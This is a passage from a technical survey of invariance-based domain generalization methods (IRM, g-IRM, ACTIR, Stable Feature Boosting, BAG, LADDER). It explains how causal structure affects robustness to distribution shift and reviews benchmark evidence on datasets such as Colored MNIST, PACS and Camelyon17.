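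In the confounded-descendant case, the result is reversed, and IRM does better than g-IRM. IRM uses X₁ alone and reaches 75% accuracy, while g-IRM always outputs 0, which is a 50% guess. g-IRM fails because reweighting makes the relationship between X₁ and Y, which was the same in every domain, differ between domains. In the first domain, X₁ is −1 in 90% of examples, so Y is −1 in 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Both are −1 in 67.5% of examples and both are +1 in 7.5%. To balance the labels, g-IRM multiplies the weight of examples with Y = −1 by 0.5/0.7 and those with Y = +1 by 0.5/0.3. This lowers the agreement between X₁ and Y from 75% to about 61% (0.675 × 0.714 + 0.075 × 1.667). Agreement also falls to 61% in the second domain, which is a mirror image of the first, but only to 72% in the other two.

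The two domains at 61% also differ from each other. After reweighting, when X₁ = +1, the chance that Y = +1 is 87.5% in the first and 56% in the second. No single rule for predicting Y from X₁ is best in all four domains, but 50% is the best constant guess in each because the labels are now balanced.

Balancing the labels therefore assumes that the label causes the features. If a feature causes the label instead, balancing can remove a good feature. According to Wang and Veitch, people who use IRM often balance labels routinely and without documenting it, because they consider it a harmless way to handle uneven data.

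Even the right version of IRM can fail. The experiments used IRMv1, a practical shortcut from Arjovsky and colleagues. It multiplies the model's output by a number w and penalizes the squared slope of each domain's risk at w = 1, so it only checks whether rescaling the output would lower that risk. Kamath and colleagues found that the wrong predictor can pass this check. With X₁ agreeing with Y 90% of the time and X₂ agreeing 80% and 75% of the time in two training domains, the loss in a reversed test domain was 0.18 for exact IRM and 0.28 for ERM, but 0.38 for the version that checks only rescaling. Wang and Veitch deliberately avoided such settings to isolate the effect of causal structure. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a related failure in which a representation matches the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data but matches ERM on nearly all of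 a sufficiently distant test domain.

### Is Colored MNIST anti-causal?

The two-bit problem is a simplification of Colored MNIST, the image test that Arjovsky and colleagues used to demonstrate IRM. They label a handwritten digit 0 if it is between 0 and 4 and 1 otherwise, then flip that label with probability 25%. They then pick red or green to match the final label in 80% of the images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. In this procedure the digit causes the label and the label causes the color, so the problem is confounded-descendant, which is the structure IRM suits. Wang and Veitch, however, describe this standard example as anti-causal and call that "remarkable".

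Both causal interpretations are consistent with the two-bit version when the labels are balanced, as Wang and Veitch acknowledge in their appendix. IRM and g-IRM then accept the same representations, because the labels need no reweighting.

IRM fails only after Wang and Veitch add prior shift while holding P(X₁ | Y) fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues had excluded this change because it alters how the average of Y depends on its causes. They would allow a change in the mix of digits, and IRM still works after the equivalent change in the confounded-descendant experiment. The anti-causal experiment is therefore a fair warning about applying IRM to problems like retinal screening, where the label causes the image and disease rates differ, but it doesn't show a flaw in IRM's own demonstration.

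### When invariance makes predictions robust

Even if a method finds the right invariant representation, whether a predictor trained on it will do well in a new domain still depends on the causal structure.

The result is most favorable for confounded-descendant data. P(Y | φ(X)) is the same in every domain, so the best predictor on top of φ in training is also the best in the new domain. Its risk can still change, since the new domain may have more cases that are hard to predict. Kamath and colleagues give an example where, because of this, IRM selects the wrong predictor from several invariant ones. It selects the one with the lowest training loss, but another performs better in other domains.

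There is no general guarantee for confounded-outcome data because U affects Y directly. In the extreme case where U is the identity of the domain, Y could depend on the features in a completely different way in each domain. In the review example, electronics buyers might find long reviews helpful and book buyers might find them tedious. A representation that ignores the writer's mood would not fix that. The exception, from the 2021 paper, is when the effects of U and of the invariant features add up instead of interacting.

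For anti-causal data, only prior shift can go wrong. Write ℓ_y for the average loss among examples with label y. If φ(X) ⊥ E | Y holds in both the training domain e and the new domain e′, then ℓ_y is the same in both, and

R_e′(w ∘ φ) = Σ_y P_e′(y) ℓ_y = E_{P_e}[ (P_e′(Y) / P_e(Y)) · L(Y, w(φ(X))) ]

For example, suppose a model misses 10% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 30% of healthy ones. It is wrong 20% of the time at a clinic where half the patients are sick (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3), and 28% of the time where 10% are sick (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3). No disease rate can push the error above 30%, so the damage is limited. But the model may be far from the best one for the second clinic, where calling everyone healthy would be wrong only 10% of the time. Wang and Veitch think that large changes in label frequencies are uncommon in practice, though they give no figures, and conclude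 that invariance will often give robustness in anti-causal problems.

The formula also requires φ(X) ⊥ E | Y to hold in the new domain, which training domains alone can't establish. If a different camera at the new clinic made the model miss 40% of sick patients, the error at a 50% disease rate would be 35%, and no one could have predicted that from the training data. This problem seems common. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many algorithms learn representations that are invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones, and that errors tend to be larger where invariance on the unseen domains is weaker.

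Unlabeled data from the new domain may not help either. In simulations from *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), keeping a spurious feature improves predictions if the shift affects a variable that the predictors don't use, and worsens them if a large shift affects the feature itself. Both shifts can produce the same distribution of observed features. A method that chooses features based on that distribution then makes the same choices in both cases, and its error falls between those of always keeping the feature and always dropping it.

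### What benchmarks show

Invariance methods have a poor record on real data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and nine algorithms, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. Results on WILDS, a 2021 collection of domain shifts from real applications, led to much the same conclusion.

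Wang and Veitch suggest that the methods often didn't match the problems. They argue that many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, but that the evaluations, particularly WILDS, left out methods that enforce φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. In support, they cite Combes and colleagues (2020), who found that matching representations within each label consistently beat matching them overall on tasks that Wang and Veitch consider anti-causal. They also cite Wiles and colleagues (2021), who found that learned data augmentation consistently helped. Their method can be viewed as enforcing the same conditional independence.

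The theory predicts the first result, and Kaur and colleagues separately derived that in anti-causal graphs one has to condition on Y whenever the spurious attribute is correlated with the label. The second result is weaker evidence because good augmentation should help under all three structures, so its success doesn't show that matching the structure matters. Both explanations also came after the results.

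Some results go against the theory. PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, looks anti-causal, since the kind of object determines what the picture shows. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reproduces the DomainBed scores on it. ERM averaged 85.5% and IRM 83.5%. DANN, which matches representations overall, scored 83.7%, while its conditional version CDANN, which should do better according to the theory, scored 82.6%. The gap is small, and PACS may not fit CISA at all, since Behnam and Wang's test rejected all three independence conditions on it. In that case, the theory can't be used to choose a method for one of the field's standard benchmarks.

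Accuracy on a new domain also depends on how strongly a condition is enforced. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the weight on a within-label penalty on PACS. Accuracy on the new domain was highest at a weight of 0.01 and collapsed at much larger weights. At those weights, the representation had lost most of its information about the domain and some of the information needed to recognize the objects.

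IRM's advantage over ERM can be small even on Colored MNIST. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a version in which, with 500 training examples, IRM scored 72% on the new domain and ERM scored 69%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91% and 90%.

The broadest challenge comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), a study of tabular data about people. Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics, and sorted the features by their causal relation to the label. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. Within error bars, models with all the features were at least as accurate on new domains as models with only the causes on every task. In seven of the 16 tasks, models that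 used only the clearest causes did little more than predict the most common label. IRM and similar methods, which they could run on eight tasks, never outperformed ordinary models trained with a broader set of plausible causes.

These results partly fit Veitch's account. In all five tasks that had features caused by the label, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy on new domains, and under CISA such features can be invariant. The diabetes task fits less well because it closely resembles Wang and Veitch's medical-test example of confounded-descendant data, where, under their theory, a predictor should use only the causes.

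Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the data lacked the kind of shift that causal methods protect against. They examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many features labeled as causes, such as birthplace and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relationships with the label, while many other features barely changed. This suggests that some features were wrongly labeled as causes or that there were unmeasured confounders. In their own simulation, a model with all the features performed better when nothing changed, and the causal model performed better when the non-causal features reversed their relationship with the label.

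That defense is reasonable, but if causal features are this unstable in ordinary data, the stable mechanisms that the theory assumes may be hard to find there. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory's mathematics but question how often its assumptions hold, and they leave it to its supporters to produce real datasets where causal methods perform better.

There is more general evidence that the benchmarks are part of the problem. On many of them, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new domains, which shouldn't happen if the extra accuracy comes from spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a shift would reveal that a model depends on such features. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed a positive correlation between the two accuracies,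 so they are probably poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. ERM's good scores on them are therefore weak evidence that it would work in a clinic where the link between lighting and disease reverses.

Averages over a test set can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of similar examples on which models performed worse the better they performed on familiar data. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Because they searched specifically for such groups, their results show that the failures exist but not how often a typical user would encounter them.

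Very large training sets can hide the problem too, because they contain examples from almost every domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. When CLIP was trained only on natural images, or only on renditions such as drawings, it generalized to the other kind about as poorly as models trained on the much smaller ImageNet dataset.

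## An algorithm for problems where the label causes the features

Jiang and Veitch worked out how to train a model that satisfies the condition suited to anti-causal problems. The older advice to predict Y only from its causes is useless here, since a retinal photograph, for example, contains none of them.

They set two goals. One is a predictor g(X) that works in every domain without adjustment. Such a predictor has to ignore information that could be useful locally, such as the darkness of the photographs at a clinic where dark rooms and disease go together. The other goal is therefore a representation h(X) of this unstable information, from which one can build a better predictor for a new clinic with only a few labeled photographs. The predictor for domain e is

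f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X)

The outputs are log odds, or one score per class if there are several classes. M^e is a matrix of weights and the only part that differs between domains. Estimating a few weights takes far fewer examples than retraining a network.

Ideally, g depends only on the invariant part of the features, X_z^⊥, and h only on the remaining part, X_z. Jiang and Veitch also assume that X_z^⊥ has no effect on X_z, an assumption that CISA does not require. In their example, one can change the object in a picture without changing the background. A retinal camera with automatic exposure might violate this assumption, because a large pale lesion would darken the rest of the photograph.

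### Separating the two parts

Nobody observes Z, so the algorithm needs some other sign that it has split the features correctly. Theorem 2 of the paper provides one. If g depends only on X_z^⊥ and h only on X_z, then

g(X) ⊥ h(X) | Y

The proof follows from the graph. Disease (Y) affects both parts of the photograph, and poverty affects one part through disease and the other through lighting. Both connections pass through Y, and conditioning on Y blocks them. An arrow from X_z^⊥ to X_z would create a connection that conditioning on Y does not block, which is why the proof needs the extra assumption.

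This condition differs from φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, which Wang and Veitch derived for the same structure. Jiang and Veitch's algorithm, ACTIR, compares two parts of the same photograph and never directly compares the distribution of g between clinics. The clinics matter because each has its own M^e.

Full conditional independence is hard to measure, so ACTIR penalizes violations of a weaker condition. If A ⊥ B | D, then

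E[A · (B − E[B | D])] = 0

because B − E[B | D] averages to zero for each value of D, and multiplying by an independent A doesn't change that. Here A is the output of g, B is the domain-specific correction and D is the label. In practice, one subtracts from each correction the average correction among examples with the same label, multiplies by the output of g, and averages over the data. This gives the covariance of the two outputs within each label, averaged over the labels.

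Zero covariance is much weaker than independence. If B is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and A = B², then B determines A completely, but their covariance is zero. A positive covariance among sick patients can also cancel a negative one among healthy patients.

### Training

ACTIR uses one neural network, Φ, for both parts, since they can share low-level features such as edges. It writes the predictor as

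f^e(X) = (W^b + W^e) Φ(X)

Jiang and Veitch fix W^b in advance so that it copies the first few outputs of the network and ignores the rest. Those outputs are g(X). This costs nothing, because training can put whatever g needs into those positions. W^e differs between domains and produces the correction M^e h(X). The training problem has two levels:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ γ R_e((W^b + W^e)Φ) + (1 − γ) R_e(W^b Φ) ]

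subject to W^e ∈ argmin_W [ R_e((W^b + W)Φ) + λ C(W^b Φ, WΦ, Y) ] for every training domain e

C is the covariance penalty, λ is its weight, and γ, between 0 and 1, balances the risk of the adapted predictors against the risk of g alone. The lower level requires each domain's correction to be the best one given the network and the penalty.

Solving the lower-level problem again after every change to Φ would be slow. At its solution, the slope with respect to W^e should be zero, so ACTIR adds the squared slope to the loss and trains all the parameters together. IRMv1 uses a similar shortcut, but it takes the slope only with respect to a single scale factor on the output, rather than every weight in W^e.

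After training, one can use g in a new domain unchanged, or fine-tune the last layer with a few labels from that domain. Fine-tuning took 20 steps in most of the experiments.

### A two-feature example

The simplest test is a two-bit problem like the one used to test g-IRM, with both labels equally common. X_z^⊥ agrees with Y 75% of the time in every domain. X_z agrees with Y 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% of the time in the test domain. In the test domain, a model that predicts the opposite of X_z would be right 90% of the time, while one that uses X_z^⊥ would be right 75% of the time. However, the first model has to learn from the test domain that the relationship has reversed.

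The best possible log odds show how ACTIR can tell the features apart. They are 1.10 X_z^⊥ + 2.94 X_z in the first training domain and 1.10 X_z^⊥ + 0.85 X_z in the second. X_z^⊥ can go into the fixed part g because its weight is the same in both domains, while X_z has to go into the correction because its weight changes. Independence alone could not determine which feature goes where, because g(X) ⊥ h(X) | Y would still hold if the two swapped places. In the test domain the weight on X_z is −2.20, so X_z always outweighs X_z^⊥, and even the best possible predictor is right only 90% of the time.

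Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that ACTIR may not recover the right split. For example, if X_z had agreed with Y 95% of the time in both training domains, its weight would have been constant too, and ACTIR could have put it into g.

The covariance penalty can also fail to rule out a wrong g, even in this example. One such g is 1.23 X_z^⊥ + 0.23 X_z. With suitable corrections, it gives the best possible predictor in both training domains, and its penalty is zero because the covariance due to X_z^⊥ cancels the covariance due to X_z. It also has a lower training risk than the correct g, so it scores better on the objective. The error is harmless here because the sign of g still follows X_z^⊥, but it might matter if the unstable feature were stronger.

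Jiang and Veitch compared ACTIR with ERM, IRM and MAML, a standard method that trains networks to be easy to fine-tune. They also used a version of Colored MNIST in which color agrees with the label as often as X_z does above. The table gives accuracy in the test domain, in percent, before and after fine-tuning on 10 labeled examples:

| Method | Two features: before | Two features: after | Colored MNIST: before | Colored MNIST: after |
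|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 11.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 74.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| MAML | 17.1 | 44.0 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| ACTIR | 74.8 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 85.3 |

On the two-feature data, IRM performs as well as ACTIR before adaptation but does not improve when adapted with labels, presumably because its representation has dropped X_z. On Colored MNIST, ACTIR performs better than IRM both before and after adaptation. The outputs of the units that make up g have the same distribution for both colors, while another unit's output changes sharply with color, even though the algorithm was given no information that color mattered.

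For the Colored MNIST result, however, Jiang and Veitch chose the training settings on a validation domain where color agreed with the label only 20% of the time, so the tuning already favored models that could handle a reversal. The usual objection to this dataset, that the digit causes the label, matters less here because color depends only on the label. Shape and color are therefore independent given the label, as ACTIR requires.

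### Real images and the Camelyon17 dispute

The most practical test was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The task is to predict whether the center of an image contains tumor tissue. Jiang and Veitch trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth. Without adaptation, ACTIR was 77.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for IRM and 70.8% for ERM. It also improved more than the others when given a few labels from the new hospital.

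This advantage over ERM may be due to poor tuning. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) started from Jiang and Veitch's code, lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ and stopped training early. ERM and IRM then both reached 90.2%. They found ACTIR harder to tune, so they repeated its published 77.7% and noted that it was probably too low. A well-tuned ACTIR might also reach 90%, but the original comparison is no longer evidence that it beats ERM on medical images. The identical scores of ERM and IRM suggest that invariance adds little on this dataset.

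A later comparison by Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, doesn't settle the matter. They proposed another method for anti-causal problems, ACIA, which first learns features that include the effects of the domain and then filters those effects out. On Camelyon17 they report 84.4% for ACIA, 60.5% for ACTIR and 52.0% for IRM. Their table has no result for ordinary training (ERM), and even ACIA's score is below the 90.2% that Eastwood and colleagues got with it. The baselines were probably also badly tuned, since three of the ten scored 41% or less on a yes-or-no question.

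On PACS, Jiang and Veitch trained on three of the four styles and tested on the fourth. They resampled the images so that each kind of object was equally common in every style. ACTIR was more accurate than ERM on paintings (82.6% against 79.3%), cartoons (76.6% against 74.3%) and photographs (94.2% against 93.0%), but less accurate on sketches (62.1% against 65.4%). It also adapted poorly to sketches. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training domains were not diverse enough, since all three have color and sketches do not. This fits the two-feature example, where ACTIR can only identify a feature as unstable if its relationship with the label varies across the training domains.

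The experiment on VLCS, a dataset that combines four collections of photographs, tested ACTIR under prior shift, where label frequencies differ between domains. The 2021 guarantee for invariant predictors doesn't cover this case. ACTIR gained 2.4 and 1.5 points over ERM on two collections and lost 0.1 and 0.2 on the others. It averaged 76.5%, compared with 75.6% for ERM and 76.4% for MAML. ACTIR therefore still did better than ERM on average despite prior shift, but the benefit was small.

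### A problem on which ACTIR fails

Jiang and Veitch also constructed a counterexample with binary variables. A feature X_y causes the label Y, which takes the opposite value 75% of the time. Y then influences Z, and a second feature, X_z, is 1 if Z and X_y differ and 0 if they are equal. This breaks the anti-causal structure, because X_y causes Y, and the extra assumption, because X_y affects X_z. In the test domain, ACTIR was 43.5% accurate, compared with 69.6% for IRM and 11.6% for ERM. Ten labels raised ACTIR's accuracy to 64.2%.

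They attribute the failure to the loss of conditional independence. In the first training domain, X_y and X_z agree in 95% of examples with Y = 1 but only 5% of those with Y = 0, so the two features are dependent given the label.

This explanation seems incomplete. ACTIR's penalty can't detect the dependence between the two raw features, because their covariance is positive when Y = 1 and negative by the same amount when Y = 0. ACTIR could also have found a good solution that satisfies even the full independence condition, by using X_y for g and Z for the correction. A network can recover Z by checking whether X_y and X_z differ, and Z is independent of X_y given Y.

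ACTIR apparently found such a solution only some of the time. The standard error of 2.6 points over 100 datasets implies a standard deviation of about 26 points between datasets. One plausible reason is that it does too little to keep unstable information out of g, as in the two-feature example above.

### Adapting without labels

Eastwood and colleagues' own method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), keeps ACTIR's covariance penalty but adds IRM's penalty to keep the stable predictor stable. It also needs no labels from the new domain. In place of a particular causal graph, SFB makes three assumptions about the stable feature X_S and the unstable feature X_U:

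- X_S and X_U are independent given the label, within each domain.
- The chance of each label given X_S is the same in every domain.
- X_S says at least something about the label in the new domain.

SFB labels the new domain's examples with the stable predictor's predictions, called pseudo-labels, which can be wrong. It then trains a second predictor to predict these pseudo-labels from X_U. Training the combined predictor on them would achieve nothing, because the stable predictor already matches them perfectly.

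The second predictor has to be corrected for the teacher's mistakes. Let ε₁ be the share of positive examples that get a positive pseudo-label Ŷ, and ε₀ the share of negative examples that get a negative one. X_S and X_U are independent given the label, so these rates don't depend on X_U, and

P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) = ε₁ P(Y = 1 | X_U) + (1 − ε₀)(1 − P(Y = 1 | X_U))

Solving for the unknown probability gives

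P(Y = 1 | X_U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

SFB can estimate every term on the right without true labels, provided that the stable predictor's probabilities are accurate. In the two-feature example, the stable predictor gives a positive label a probability of either 75% or 25%, and SFB draws a positive pseudo-label with that probability. Both ε₀ and ε₁ are then 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. In the test domain, 40% of the examples with X_U = +1 get a positive pseudo-label. The formula then gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 10%, which is the true share of positives among those examples. SFB therefore detects the reversal even though the stable predictor is right only 75% of the time.

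Finally, SFB adds the log odds from the two predictors and subtracts the log odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise count twice. Eastwood and colleagues proved that, under the three assumptions, the result converges to the best possible predictor for the new domain as the amount of unlabeled data grows.

On the two-feature data, SFB went from 74.7% to 89.2% without any labels, about as high as ACTIR got with 10. On Jiang and Veitch's counterexample, it scored 74.9% before adaptation and 88.6% after. This surprised Eastwood and colleagues, because the raw features violate the independence assumption. They suggest that the violation may be weak in the test domain or that a weaker condition may be enough. Another possible explanation, given above, is that the network can recover Z, which does satisfy the assumption. SFB's good score before adaptation also supports the idea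 that ACTIR didn't protect g enough, since SFB uses the same independence penalty and adds one for stability.

On Colored MNIST, SFB's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 88.1%, though Eastwood and colleagues chose its training settings using data from the test domain, as is common on this benchmark. A simpler approach, updating all the layers of an IRM model on its own pseudo-labels, reached 87.2% when color was strongly reversed, close to SFB's 88.7% in the same comparison. When color carried no information, it scored 63.5%, against 69.2% for SFB. On PACS sketches, where ACTIR had lost to ERM, SFB scored 71.8%. But on Camelyon17 it scored 90.3%, practically the same as ERM.

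### Prior shift and changing rules

SFB's second assumption, Y ⊥ E | X_S, is the condition for confounded-descendant data. It generally fails in anti-causal problems when disease rates differ between clinics, for the same reason that IRM does. Li, Deng and colleagues addressed this in *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) with a method called BAG. BAG learns the label frequencies during training and divides them out of the odds, leaving the factor in Bayes's rule that is the same at every clinic. It accounts for the new clinic's disease rate through the unstable predictor, which it adapts with pseudo-labels much as SFB does. BAG also uses the unstable features to estimate which training domains the new one resembles, and gives more weight to predictors trained for those domains.

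BAG averaged 83.4% on PACS, compared with 81.2% for SFB, 79.0% for ACTIR and 78.0% for ERM. On DomainNet, a larger collection of images in six styles, BAG averaged 44.8%, SFB 43.5%, ERM 40.9% and ACTIR 38.7%. ACTIR therefore does not consistently outperform ordinary training. However, its PACS score is for the fixed predictor g, while SFB and BAG had already adapted to unlabeled images from the test domain. The PACS comparison therefore leaves out the adaptation that ACTIR was designed for. On DomainNet, BAG outperformed GMDG, another recent method, by only 0.2 points.

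All these methods assume that some part of the features has a fixed relationship with the label, at least after adjusting for label frequencies. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the rule that connects the causal features to the label vary with the domain, much as in Wang and Veitch's confounded-outcome structure. Its method, LADDER, describes each domain by a number c and estimates that number for the new domain. A fixed predictor effectively uses the same value, c_inv, everywhere. If the true value is c₀ and the estimate is ĉ, LADDER has the lower excess risk whenever

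|c₀ − ĉ| < √(μ/L) · |c₀ − c_inv|

where μ and L are constants that depend on the loss. Adapting is therefore worthwhile if the new domain is far enough from the one the fixed rule suits and the estimate is accurate enough. In a domain close to c_inv, even a small error in the estimate can forfeit this guarantee.
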